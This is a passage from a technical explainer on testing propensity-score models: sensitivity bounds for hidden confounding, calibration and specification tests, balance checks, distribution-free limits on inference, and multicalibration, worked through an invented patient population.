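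The two ranges differ more when X predicts the outcome well. Dorn and Guo give an example in which a coin toss decides treatment and the outcome is X plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With Λ = 2, the sharp range for the average outcome under treatment is about −0.27 to 0.27, however much X varies. If X has a standard deviation of 3, Zhao and colleagues' range is at least as wide as −0.85 to 0.85. A study could therefore look fragile only because the method used to check it gives too wide a range.

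For outcomes that follow a bell curve, the width of the sharp range is proportional to the noise that remains once X is known. Measuring good predictors of the outcome therefore makes a study less sensitive to unmeasured confounders. If X and the treatment predict the outcome perfectly, the range is a single point for any Λ. In the invented population, this would happen if researchers recorded B.

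Dorn and Guo's method requires an estimate of the outcome's quantiles given X. In large samples, a poor estimate makes the range too wide rather than too narrow. Dorn, Guo and Kallus obtain valid bounds even if most of the models involved are wrong. With yes/no outcomes, their method needs only the propensity and outcome models that a doubly robust estimate already uses.

### Choosing the limit

The data don't determine Λ, so researchers have to judge which values are plausible, for example by comparing the hidden factor with recorded ones. In the invented population, A multiplies the odds of treatment by 6, so a hidden factor with less than half that influence would be enough to explain the whole estimate. A researcher who found this should not be confident that the treatment does harm.

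Λ can also allow for a propensity model with the wrong functional form, if researchers apply the limit to the fitted model's odds instead of the true odds given X. Zhao and colleagues tried this in four simulations with a misspecified logistic model. The model's log-odds were off by up to 0.65, which corresponds to a Λ of about 1.9. But a Λ of about 1.1 was enough for the range to include the true answer in three simulations, and 1.2 in the fourth, because most errors were much smaller than the largest.

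Researchers have since adapted Tan's limit to other kinds of treatment. *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025) covers treatments given in continuous doses. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) covers treatments repeated over time and applies the method to whether being a victim of crime leads people to offend. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) deals with hidden confounding and poor overlap together.

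A variable that amplifies bias when researchers adjust for it can also help them estimate a treatment's effect. Doctors treat 70% of patients with A and 30% of those without, yet half of each group return to hospital. If the treatment raised everyone's chance of returning by 0.238, patients with A would return more often by 0.4 × 0.238 = 0.095. They do not, so the effect is 0 if A affects returns only through the treatment and is unrelated to any hidden confounder. This instrumental variable method gives the right answer here without using B, but researchers cannot confirm the assumptions about A from the data.

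*Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) combines an instrument with Tan's limit on hidden confounding. It derives the sharp range of effects under both assumptions, and the conditions that the observed data must meet if both are true. It applies the method to emergency-department visits in the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, in which a lottery decided who could apply for Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In that study, the two assumptions together can support stronger conclusions than a limit on confounding alone.

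## How can correct specification be tested?

Researchers can test a model only against recorded facts. If the model is correctly specified, its error D − q averages zero in every group of cases defined by X. Researchers therefore look for a group in which the event happens more or less often than the model predicts, and work out whether chance could explain the gap. The errors they can find depend on the groups the test covers.

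### Tests of calibration

A calibration test groups cases by the model's output. The overconfident model assigns a treatment probability of 0.1 to patients with neither fact, although doctors treat 20% of them. If the true probability were 0.1, the treated share among n such patients would have a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / n). With 81 patients this is 0.033, so the gap of 0.1 is three standard errors. These patients are a quarter of the population, so a sample of about 324 patients is enough to detect the error.

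This calculation is easy because the model has only four outputs. Most models give almost every case its own output, so researchers usually sort the outputs into bins to draw a reliability diagram. Wide bins can hide errors, because errors inside a bin partly cancel. If the researcher splits the overconfident model's outputs into two bins at 0.5, the gap in each bin is only 0.05, and it takes 1,188 patients to put either gap three standard errors from zero. Narrow bins hold few cases, so their observed frequencies are noisy. With ten cases in a bin near 0.5, the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.16, so even a calibrated model's diagram will zigzag around the diagonal.

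The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which dates from 1980, turns the binned comparison into one number. The researcher sorts the cases by output, usually into ten groups of equal size, and adds up

(O − E)² / (n q̄ (1 − q̄))

over the groups, where O is the number of events in a group, E the number the model predicts, n the number of cases and q̄ their average output. For a calibrated model, this total approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard reference curve for sums of squared errors.

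In a sample of 324 patients, with one group for each output, the overconfident model predicts 8.1 treated patients among those with neither fact, but doctors treat about 16.2. This group adds 9 to the total, as does the group with both facts. The total is therefore 18, while a calibrated model would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. With the two wide bins, the same patients give a total of 4.3, below the corresponding limit of 6.0. The test result can therefore depend on how the researcher groups the cases.

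David Cox's recalibration regression, from 1958, needs no bins. The researcher fits

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the output.

A calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. If a differs from 0 while b is 1, the outputs are too high or too low throughout. If b is below 1, they are too extreme. With unlimited data, the estimates for the overconfident model would be a = 0 and b = 0.65. Since the test estimates only two numbers, it can detect these common distortions in fairly small samples, but it may miss a calibration curve that crosses the diagonal several times.

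In 2021 Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan proposed drawing reliability diagrams with isotonic regression, so that the data determine the bins. The method starts with a separate bin for each output and merges neighbouring bins whenever the higher output has the lower event frequency. For the model with swapped outputs, 60% of patients with an output of 0.4 receive the treatment, but only 40% of those with an output of 0.6. The method merges the two groups and plots both outputs at an event frequency of 0.5. Both points lie off the diagonal, so the diagram still shows the miscalibration.

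Isotonic regression is harder to use for formal tests because it tends to overfit, which makes models with little or no miscalibration look miscalibrated (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026, *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*). Dimitriadis and Puke instead recalibrate forecasts with a straight line, following a regression that Mincer and Zarnowitz introduced in 1969. For the overconfident model, the best straight line removes 0.0047 of the 0.005 calibration loss.

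Their method splits a forecaster's average score into miscalibration, discrimination (which corresponds to resolution in the meteorologists' split) and the uncertainty of the outcome. They derive the sampling distribution of the miscalibration and discrimination terms for a pair of forecasters, so a researcher can test whether one forecaster is worse calibrated than the other, or discriminates better.

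One of their applications compares two models that forecast the daily variance of returns on American stock-index futures. The usual calibration test rejects the model that uses prices from within each day, with a p-value of 0.001, but not a simpler model, with a p-value of 0.991. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model is calibrated.) Yet the rejected model has the better average score, 1.775 against 2.522, where lower is better. Miscalibration adds only 0.034 to its score, while its better discrimination lowers the score by 0.78. With enough data, a test can reject a model for an error too small to matter, so the calibration loss, here 0.034, deserves as much attention as the p-value.

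### Comparing the scores of treated and untreated people

Economists have their own tests for propensity scores, which grew out of a routine check. Before estimating an effect, they often plot the distributions of estimated scores for treated and untreated people to see whether they overlap. Shaikh, Simonsen and colleagues (2009), in *A specification test for the propensity score*, showed that these distributions also help show whether the model is correctly specified.

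Let f(u) be the density of the score in the whole population, and f₁(u) and f₀(u) its densities among the treated and the untreated. If the scores are correct, a share u of the people with score u receive the treatment. Therefore

f₁(u) P(D = 1) = u f(u) and f₀(u) P(D = 0) = (1 − u) f(u).

Dividing one equation by the other gives

f₁(u) / f₀(u) = [P(D = 0) / P(D = 1)] × u / (1 − u).

Half the patients in the invented population receive the treatment, so the factor in square brackets is 1. For each output, the share of treated patients with that output, divided by the share of untreated patients with it, should therefore equal the odds of treatment the output implies.

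| Model and output | Share of treated patients | Share of untreated patients | Ratio | Odds implied by the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, 0.1 | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident, 0.4 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Coarse, 0.3 | 30% | 70% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Coarse, 0.7 | 70% | 30% | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The overconfident model breaks the rule at 0.1, but the coarse model satisfies it exactly.

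Sant'Anna and Song work with cumulative distributions instead of densities, because estimating a density requires the researcher to choose how much to smooth the data. They show that the rule is equivalent to

E[(D − q) × 1{q ≤ u}] = 0 for every u from 0 to 1,

where 1{q ≤ u} equals 1 for people with a score of at most u and 0 for everyone else. If this holds at both u = 0.4 and u = 0.5, then subtracting one equation from the other shows that the errors of people with scores between 0.4 and 0.5 also average zero. The same argument works for any interval, however narrow, so the condition is equivalent to

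E[D − q | q] = 0.

The average of D among people with output q is c(q), the height of the calibration curve, so the condition is c(q) = q, which is calibration. Both tests use this condition as their null hypothesis, the claim they assume to be true until the data contradict it. They are therefore tests of calibration, although they are presented as tests of whether the propensity score is correctly specified.

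### How the two tests work

Shaikh and colleagues look at pairs of people with similar scores. Write e = D − q for a person's error. Their statistic is the average over all pairs of

(1/h) K((qᵢ − qⱼ)/h) eᵢ eⱼ,

where K is a bell-shaped function that gives pairs with similar scores the most weight, and the bandwidth h determines how similar the scores have to be. If the model is calibrated, the errors of two people with the same score are unrelated, so their products average zero. If the event happens too often or too rarely at that score, the two errors tend to have the same sign and the average is positive. Two patients to whom the overconfident model gives 0.1 have errors that average 0.1 each, so their product averages 0.01. For two patients with the same output from the coarse model, it averages 0.

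Sant'Anna and Song's statistic needs no bandwidth. They sort people by score and keep a running total of the errors:

R(u) = (1/√n) × the sum of the errors of everyone with q ≤ u.

For a calibrated model, R(u) fluctuates around zero. For the overconfident model, R(u)/√n approaches 0.025 at a score of 0.1, stays there until 0.6, and returns to 0 at 0.9, where the errors have the opposite sign. The test can use either the average of R(u)² over the sample (the Cramér–von Mises statistic) or the largest absolute value of R(u) (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic).

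Both statistics are harder to interpret when the researcher has fitted the model to the same data. For example, a logistic regression with a constant term makes the errors in the sample add up to zero, so the running total has to end at zero even if the model is wrong. Fitting to the same data also makes the distribution of R(u) depend on the fitting method, such as maximum likelihood or least squares.

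Sant'Anna and Song solve this problem by changing the weights in the running total. Let g(X) be the amount by which q changes when a parameter of the model changes slightly. They regress 1{q ≤ u} on g(X) across the sample and use each person's residual as the weight, a step called projection. In the simplest case, the model has one parameter, which raises or lowers everyone's probability equally. The weight is then 1{q ≤ u} minus its average, so the weights add up to zero. A small error in the estimated parameter shifts everyone's prediction error by the same amount, which leaves the weighted total unchanged. With several parameters, the same argument applies to each of them in large samples.

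After the projection, the test can no longer detect an error that looks just like a small change in the parameters. Sant'Anna and Song argue that tests of this general type have very little power against such errors anyway, and that ignoring these errors can give the test more power against others.

How large the statistic would be by chance depends on the data, so Sant'Anna and Song simulate it with a multiplier bootstrap. They multiply each person's error by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, recompute the statistic, and repeat this many times. Because of the projection, they do not have to refit the model each time. The random numbers remove any systematic pattern in the errors but preserve the amount of noise. If the real statistic is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, the test rejects the model at the 5% level.

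### Results on simulated and real data

Sant'Anna and Song compared the two tests on simulated data in which the true average effect of the treatment was 1. They generated 1,000 datasets for each design and fitted a probit model (a close relative of logistic regression) in which each trait enters separately. The table gives results for datasets of 400 people. The range for Shaikh and colleagues' test covers four bandwidths.

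| How treatment really depends on the traits | Sant'Anna and Song's test rejects | Shaikh and colleagues' test rejects | Average bias of the weighting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two traits, model correct | 5% | 0.4–4% | 0.01 |
| Two traits, with an interaction | 91% | 19–50% | −3.50 |
| Two traits, with squares | 69% | 2–38% | 0.00 |
| Ten traits, with an interaction | 26% | 5–7% | 0.61 |
| Ten traits, with squares | 30% | 3–5% | 0.97 |

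Shaikh and colleagues had reported that their test had much greater power than competing tests against many kinds of error. In these simulations, however, the running-total test did better in every misspecified design, and the choice of bandwidth strongly affected the older test. The test result also did not always match whether the estimated effect was biased. With two traits and squares, the test often rejected a model that gave an unbiased estimate, and with ten traits it usually accepted models that gave badly biased estimates.

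Sant'Anna and Song also applied their test to the question of whether membership of the World Trade Organization, or its predecessor GATT, affects the environment. The data came from 1990 and 1995, with 137 to 232 observations depending on the outcome. A probit model predicted membership from income per head, land area per head and how democratic the country was.

For carbon dioxide emissions, deforestation and energy depletion, the Cramér–von Mises version rejected this model with p-values of 0.01, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version did not (0.12 to 0.17). Neither version rejected a model that added interactions between the three traits. Adding the interactions changed the estimated effect of membership on annual carbon dioxide emissions from −1.29 to −1.00 tonnes per person. The test results suggest that the first model was too simple, but they are weak evidence that the second is right,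 because in simulations with 200 people and two traits, the test found the errors in the models between 16% and 62% of the time.

They warn against using the test to choose a model and then treating that model as true, because the usual standard errors of the estimated effect don't account for the choice.

### Wrong models that pass

Both tests reject the coarse model about 5% of the time at any sample size, the same rate as for a correct model, because its errors average zero at each output. The equal-weights model is also calibrated and passes, so these tests can fail to detect a wrong functional form as well as a missing variable.

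Sant'Anna and Song acknowledge this weakness, which they credit Shaikh and colleagues with pointing out, but consider such cases rather exceptional. In their example, treatment follows a probit model with two traits, but the researcher uses only the first. Suppose that, for any given value of the first trait, the second follows a bell curve with constant spread and an average that changes linearly with the first. The treatment probability given the first trait alone is then also exactly probit, so the test has no power. If the average changes nonlinearly or the spread varies, the test has some power in principle.

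Their conditions offer limited reassurance, because a misspecified model can escape detection without being exactly calibrated, and even a wrong logistic or probit model is often nearly calibrated.

Huber (2011), in *Testing for covariate balance using quantile regression and resampling methods*, gives two simulated examples of how the difference between calibration and correct specification matters for effect estimates. In one, people are more likely to receive the treatment when a trait is far from zero in either direction, but the fitted model allows only a steady rise or fall. The two sides cancel, so the model practically ignores the trait. With 4,000 people, Shaikh and colleagues' test rejected the model in 0.1% of datasets. Matching on the scores gave an average estimate of 3.07 when the true effect was 1.

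In the other example, the treatment depends on the cube of a trait but the model uses the trait itself. This distorts the scores but largely preserves their order. The test rejected the model in every dataset of 4,000 people, yet matching gave an average estimate of 1.03, while weighting, which uses the exact scores, gave 1.30. In both examples, the test would have misled a researcher who intended to match.

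### Testing the probabilities given X

Correct specification requires E[D − q | X] = 0, which means the errors average zero for each X, not only for each output. The coarse model fails this requirement because its average error among patients with neither fact is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. A sample of 189 such patients is enough to put this average three standard errors from zero.

When X takes many values, few people share the same one. Herman Bierens in 1982 and Winfried Stute in 1997 dealt with this by replacing the condition on each X with many averages over the whole sample. One version uses

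E[(D − q) × 1{X ≤ x}] = 0 for every x,

where 1{X ≤ x} picks out the people who are at or below the chosen value on every trait. If all these averages are zero, so is the average error at almost every X. In the example, the point where A and B are both absent picks out only the patients with neither fact.

This version works well with two traits. In Sant'Anna and Song's design with squares, it rejected the wrong model in 83% of datasets of 400 people, compared with 69% for their own test. With more traits, the groups become very small. Splitting ten independent traits at the median puts only one person in 1,024 in the lower half on all of them. In the ten-trait design with an interaction, this test rejected the wrong model only 5% of the time, no more often than it would reject a correct one.

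*Specification tests for generalized propensity scores using double projections* (Sant'Anna and Song, 2020) avoids these small groups by combining the traits into a single weighted sum, such as 0.6 × age + 0.8 × blood pressure, and keeping a running total of the errors as this sum increases. The test repeats this for every possible set of weights and averages the squared totals. Juan Carlos Escanciano had earlier shown that the errors average zero at every value of every such sum only if they average zero given X.

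Sorting patients by many different sums is essential. If they are sorted by A + B, the equal-weights model looks perfect, because patients with only A and patients with only B have the same sum and their errors cancel. Sorting by A − B puts patients with only B first, which reveals their average error of −0.1.

There are infinitely many possible sums, but the average over all of them has an exact formula. A second projection removes the effect of estimating the parameters, as in the 2019 test. The table compares the two tests on simulated data with ten traits and 400 people. The fitted model includes all ten traits, so the only errors are in its functional form.

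| What the fitted model gets wrong | 2019 test rejects | Double-projection test rejects | Average bias of the weighting estimate (true effect 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 5% | −0.01 |
| One interaction | 26% | 99% | 0.61 |
| Several interactions | 47% | 89% | 1.36 |
| Squares | 30% | 86% | 0.96 |
| Noise that varies with the traits | 19% | 27% | −0.11 |

The newer test detects most of the errors that the older one misses. The improvement is greatest when the model omits interactions or squared terms, which leaves errors that partly cancel among people with the same score.

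The test also covers treatments with more than two levels. Sant'Anna and Song applied it to data on 3,754 mothers in Pennsylvania, some of whom had smoked during pregnancy. It did not reject a logistic model of whether a mother smoked (p = 0.18). They also tested two models of how much she smoked. The p-value was 0.08 for an ordered logistic model, which assumes that each trait shifts the odds by the same factor at every level of smoking, and 0.72 for a model without this restriction. The choice between these two models hardly changed the conclusion. The estimated effect of smoking up to five cigarettes a day on birth weight was −279 grams with the ordered model and −250 grams with the other, and both standard errors were about 50 grams or more.

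A rejection does not show what is wrong with the model. Sant'Anna and Song (2023), in *Specification tests for generalized propensity scores using double projections*, a later version of the same paper, describe their 2019 test as checking only an implication of correct specification. They add a test that helps to locate the problem. A logistic regression uses a fixed curve, called the link function, to turn a weighted sum of the traits into a probability. The added test checks whether the model's errors average zero given the weighted sum.

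For a yes/no treatment, the model gives the same probability to everyone with the same weighted sum, so a test that conditions only on the weighted sum is again a test of calibration. If it rejects the model, recalibration will help because it changes the curve that turns the sum into a probability. If only the full test rejects the model, the weighted sum is wrong, and the researcher needs more variables or terms.

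### Balance tests

The balancing theorem suggests looking for traits that differ between treated and untreated people with the same score. Among patients with a score of 0.3 from the coarse model, 67% of the treated have B, but only 43% of the untreated do. About 190 patients with this score are enough to put the difference three standard errors from zero. A balance test on B therefore finds the error, which calibration tests miss however large the sample.

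A balance test has to include the right trait. All the patients with an output of 0.3 lack A, so a test that includes only A finds no imbalance. The overconfident model passes even if the test includes B, because each of its outputs belongs to a single type of patient. Comparing people with the same score can therefore reveal grouping loss but not miscalibration.

Lee (2007), in *On Assessing the Specification of Propensity Score Models*, starts by plotting one trait against the estimated score, with different symbols for treated and untreated people. Within any narrow vertical slice of the plot, the mix of symbols should be the same at every height. To test this, Lee divides the scores into intervals, regresses the treatment on the traits within each one, and tests whether all the coefficients are zero. Lee then combines the p-values into one statistic, the sum of −2 log p.

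Lee tried the test on simulated data modelled on an American job-training programme. When the model contained the right variables and its logistic curve was close to the true one, the test rejected the model in 2% of datasets. The rate rose to 83% when the true curve differed moderately from the logistic one and to 99% when it differed strongly. But when the curve was nearly right and the model omitted race, the test rejected it in only 11% of datasets. The rate was 1.4% when the model omitted 1974 earnings but kept 1975 earnings and added extra terms for the remaining variables.

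Lee concludes that the test has considerable power against a wrong link function but little against omitted variables. Although the overconfident model passes a balance test, power against a wrong link was probably high because fitting the wrong curve also distorted the weights on the traits, so that people with the same score no longer had the same probability.

How often the test rejected a model was a poor guide to the bias. The test almost always rejected the strongly wrong curve, yet grouping people by that curve's scores gave an estimate that was off by only $19 on average. It almost never rejected the model without 1974 earnings, whose estimate was off by $464. Lee therefore recommends combining the test with a sensitivity analysis for unobserved variables.

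Many balance tests can also miss errors because they compare only averages. In Huber's first example, the trait averages zero among both treated and untreated people, but the treated tend to have more extreme values. With 4,000 people, three common tests based on averages rejected the model in 3% to 17% of datasets. Huber's own tests, which compare the whole distribution of the trait, rejected it in every dataset.

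Other balance tests compare averages after weighting people by their scores, but these can also work poorly. In Sant'Anna and Song's 2019 simulations with two traits and 400 people, two tests of this kind rejected a correct model about 12% of the time instead of 5%, because a few people had extreme weights. Excluding people with scores below 0.05 or above 0.95 solved this. With ten traits, the same tests found the missing interaction in fewer than 1% of datasets. This may be partly because fitting a probit model already brings the averages of its own traits close to balance. Covariate-balancing weights are built to make the chosen averages match, so only checks on other features of the data are informative.

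Lee suggests that the test should match how the researcher will use the scores. In the overconfident model, B is balanced between treated and untreated patients with the same score, and stratifying by score gives the right effect. After weighting, however, 39% of the treated have B, compared with 61% of the untreated, and weighting gives the wrong effect.

### Which test finds which error

The table shows the result of each kind of test in the invented population, assuming enough data that chance doesn't matter. The balance tests check B.

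| Model | Calibration tests, including the two score-distribution tests | Tests given A and B | Balance at the same score | Balance after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Found | Found | Missed | Found |
| Swapped outputs | Found | Found | Missed | Found |
| Coarse | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| Equal weights for A and B | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| Coarse, with B unrecorded | Missed | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

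Only the tests given A and B are designed to find every error in the recorded data. Checking balance on B after weighting works equally well here because B is the trait that the scores fail to balance. The rival model uses only B, so its weighted groups match on B but differ on A, and the same check would miss that its probabilities are wrong. That error does not bias the estimated effect, because A does not influence returns to hospital.

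A researcher who plans to use the scores as weights can start with a double-projection test on all the recorded traits, then use a calibration test to decide whether recalibration would fix any error it finds. For matching, balance among people with similar scores matters more, and the test should cover every recorded trait that might affect the outcome, including those the model leaves out. In either case, a pass is reassuring only if the sample is large enough for the test to detect an error that would matter. For the coarse model, that means about 190 patients with an output of 0.3 and fact B recorded.

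## What can be established without assuming how the true probability varies?

The invented population has only four types of patient, and each type recurs, so researchers can find the true treatment probabilities by counting. Real records often include blood pressure, income and many other details, so no two people match on everything. Researchers then usually assume that p(X) follows a logistic curve, or at least that similar people have similar probabilities. Without such an assumption, no amount of ordinary data can narrow p(X) to a useful range. Researchers can avoid these assumptions if they have several outcomes for the same X, or if they settle for guarantees about groups.

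### Barber's theorem

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asks whether a method can give a useful confidence interval for p(X) that is valid whatever the distribution of the data. A 90% interval is valid if it contains p(X) for a new, randomly chosen person at least 90% of the time. This requirement is weak because the method may fail for some kinds of people if it does better for others. Even so, Barber proves that if no value of X ever repeats, a valid 90% interval must also contain the outcome D, which is 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time.

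The explanation starts from a point Roth and colleagues make about rain. A population in which everyone has a 0.5 probability of treatment produces the same kind of data as an even mixture of people certain to receive it and people certain not to, if no pattern in X separates the two groups. In the mixed population, p(X) equals D for every person, so a valid interval must contain D 90% of the time. Because the method cannot distinguish the two populations, its intervals must also contain D 90% of the time when everyone's probability is 0.5.

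A similar argument gives the length of the interval. Let f(s) be the chance that the interval contains the number s when everyone's true probability is 0.5. Now imagine a finely mixed population in which half the people have a true probability of s and the other half 1 − s. The overall treatment rate is still 0.5, so the data look the same, and validity requires

½ f(s) + ½ f(1 − s) ≥ 0.9.

This holds for every s between 0 and 1, so the average of f over s is at least 0.9. That average is the expected length of the interval, so a 90% interval must have an average length of at least 0.9, whether there are a hundred cases or a billion. Someone with no data could do equally well by reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval the tenth time.

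The minimum average length is smaller when the true probabilities are further from 0.5. If the invented population kept its four treatment rates but each patient's record were unique, Barber's formula would give a minimum of 0.75. An interval from 0.2 to 0.8 would be shorter and would contain every patient's probability, but a researcher could justify it only by knowing that all the probabilities lie in that range. Barber also constructs a valid method whose average interval length approaches the minimum in large samples if the researcher can estimate p(X) well. For patients with a true probability of 0.2, its intervals would run from 0 to a point chosen at random between 0 and 1, which would not help a doctor.

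The theorem allows for good estimates of p(X). If p(X) is logistic, a fitted logistic regression gets closer to it as the sample grows. But a researcher who doesn't assume how p(X) varies can't use the data to confirm how close the estimate is. The theorem is also consistent with specification tests that condition on all of X. With enough data, those tests find any particular error, but finer patterns of error take more data to find, and nobody knows in advance how fine the pattern is.

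Effects on individuals are even harder to pin down, according to *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (2026). Take any number y, and suppose that each untreated person's outcome would have been y higher with the treatment, and each treated person's outcome y lower without it. The records stay the same, but the treatment now raises everyone's outcome by exactly y. Such a population usually has a hidden confounder, but assuming that there is none doesn't help. The proof shows that if an interval for an individual's effect is valid for every population without a hidden confounder, it must be valid for these populations too. The interval must therefore contain each number y with the promised probability.

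### Repeated values of X

Barber's theorem applies when X never repeats, and counting works when X takes only a few values. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study the cases in between. They describe X by its effective number of values, M, which is roughly how many values it takes to cover most of the population. With n cases, the dividing line is M = n². If M is much larger, valid intervals can't become short. If M is much smaller, their length can shrink in proportion to

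M^(1/4) / n^(1/2).

The square appears because the evidence comes from pairs of cases with the same X, and 10,000 cases form about 50 million pairs. If X has 10,000 equally common values, each pair matches with probability 1/10,000, so about 5,000 pairs match and the formula gives 10/100 = 0.1. With a million values, about 50 pairs match and the formula gives 0.32. With 100 million values, which is n², the expected number of matches is less than one and the formula gives 1.

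In the case with 10,000 values, about 3,700 never appear in the data, yet a valid interval for people with those values can in theory be informative. This is possible because the guarantee holds on average over people, and the values that repeat are a random sample of all values, so the model's errors on them indicate its errors on the others.

The figure of 0.1 is only an order of magnitude. Lee and Barber's interval has large constants, and with 10,000 cases and 10,000 values it still runs from 0 to 1. Its length also depends on the accuracy of the researcher's initial model, because the interval is centred on that model's output. Lee and Barber leave a practical version for future work.

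### What a second outcome adds

Pairs of people with the same X help separate chance from error. If everyone's probability of treatment is 0.5, the two people in a pair receive different treatments half the time. If everyone's probability is 0 or 1, they always receive the same treatment. Data with only one person at each value of X can't distinguish these two populations.

The calculation is simple. Take two people with the same X, whose outcomes D₁ and D₂ are independent given X. The expected product of the model's two errors is

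E[(D₁ − q)(D₂ − q) | X] = (p − q)².

The chance variation disappears because the two outcomes vary independently. Lee and Barber's statistic reduces to this product for any value of X that appears exactly twice. For the coarse model, the product averages 0.01 among pairs of patients who match on both A and B, which equals the model's grouping loss. It takes about 4,100 such pairs to put this average three standard errors from zero. A balance test on B needs only about 190 patients, but the analyst has to guess that B is the fact that matters.

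Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train models to estimate their own errors using pairs of independent responses to the same X, such as labels from two people who look at the same picture. They train a model to predict both responses, then give it one before it predicts the other. If the model already gives the true probabilities, the first response adds no information, so the prediction stays the same. If the model lumps different cases together, the first response is a clue to which kind of case it has.

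Suppose two doctors independently decide whether to treat the same patient, and the model's only input is that the patient lacks A. The chance that both choose treatment is 0.2² = 0.04 for patients with neither fact and 0.4² = 0.16 for those with only B, so it averages 0.10. Given that one doctor chose treatment, a model calibrated on pairs of decisions raises its prediction for the other from 0.3 to 0.10/0.3 = 0.333. Multiplying the original prediction by the change gives 0.3 × 0.033 = 0.01, the variance of the true probabilities among these patients. Johnson and colleagues prove that this calculation works in general. They call a model second-order calibrated if it gives the correct average and variance of the true probabilities among the cases it does not distinguish.

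The variance gives an interval around the model's output that contains the true probability in at least 90% of cases. The interval extends on each side by the square root of ten times the variance, which is 0.32 here. That is wide, since the coarse model is never off by more than 0.1, but the interval narrows as the model improves, which Barber's intervals cannot do.

A real pair model may be miscalibrated, so Johnson and colleagues correct it with separate data. For each new pair, they divide the product of the two errors by the model's variance estimate. The average of these ratios should be 1, and they use an upper confidence limit on this average to scale the variance estimate up or down. The resulting intervals are valid without any assumption about p(X). Their demonstration used a million pairs.

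The approach was tested on 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict the share of people who would choose each label. A harder version added extra categories and scrambled pixels. The table compares each method's estimate of its own error with its actual error, both measured as mean squared error summed over the categories.

| Method | Expected error | Actual error | Expected, harder version | Actual, harder version |
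|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separately trained networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| One network with a standard uncertainty estimate | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| The same kind of network, trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The disagreement among the eight networks' predictions served as the uncertainty estimate. On the harder version, their error was almost three times as large, but their disagreement did not increase. Training on pairs gave a nearly exact uncertainty estimate on both versions without making the predictions worse.

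In another experiment, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π, such as whether a given digit is even. Johnson and colleagues divided the probability of each statement by its probability after the model had seen the same statement as a first response. A low ratio means that seeing the statement greatly raised its probability. Discarding statements with low ratios removed false ones more effectively than discarding statements to which the model gave low probability. The ratio should never exceed 1, but it exceeded 10,000 for a few garbled statements, a sign that the model was badly miscalibrated on unusual text.

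They also trained a model on the routes of experts crossing a frozen lake. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model could see the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the same kind of filter rejected routes over the lake and kept the safe route around it.

All of this requires two outcomes for the same X. Researchers can ask two people to label the same picture, but tomorrow's weather happens once, and a patient usually gets one treatment decision.

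### Calibration within chosen groups

When outcomes cannot be repeated, researchers can aim for less than p(X) itself, but a guarantee for every sizeable group of people is still too much to ask. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) considers a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If the ranges are right for 95% of patients overall, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25. A crude way to make them right for 95% of patients in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population is to use 99.5% ranges, since a method that fails for 0.5% of all patients fails for at most 5% of any tenth of them. Barber and colleagues prove that no method that is valid for every distribution can do substantially better. Researchers have better prospects if they choose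 a limited collection of groups in advance.

Multicalibration applies this idea to probabilities. A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, up to a small tolerance, within every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, and a collection might contain every group defined by a combination of four recorded traits. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) motivates the definition with an example from lending. A bank that gave every member of a poor community the community's average probability of repayment would be calibrated within that community, but it would turn away the members who could easily repay.

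The coarse model fails if the collection includes the group "has B". Among patients with B, 40% of those with an output of 0.3 and 80% of those with an output of 0.7 receive the treatment.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that repairs such failures:

1. Start with any model, for example one that outputs 0.5 for everyone.
2. For each group and each output, compare the output with the event frequency among the group's members who have that output.
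3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, move those members' outputs to the event frequency.
4. Repeat until no group needs a correction.

The table shows what happens to the coarse model if the collection contains "has B" and the group of all patients.

| Type of patient | True probability | Coarse model | After correcting patients with B | After correcting all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
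| Neither | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A only | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected Brier score | | 0.21 | 0.205 | 0.20 |

Once the predictions for patients with B are corrected, only patients without B remain at 0.3 and 0.7, so an ordinary calibration check can detect their errors. The corrections must end for the same reason as in Roth and colleagues' procedure for reconciling two models.

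With real data, the algorithm's earlier corrections determine which patients it checks next, so it could end up fitting noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with a technique from data privacy research that limits how much any one case can influence the algorithm. The number of cases required then grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Computing time is a bigger obstacle because the algorithm has to check every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, there are collections of groups for which no algorithm can avoid this kind of computational burden.

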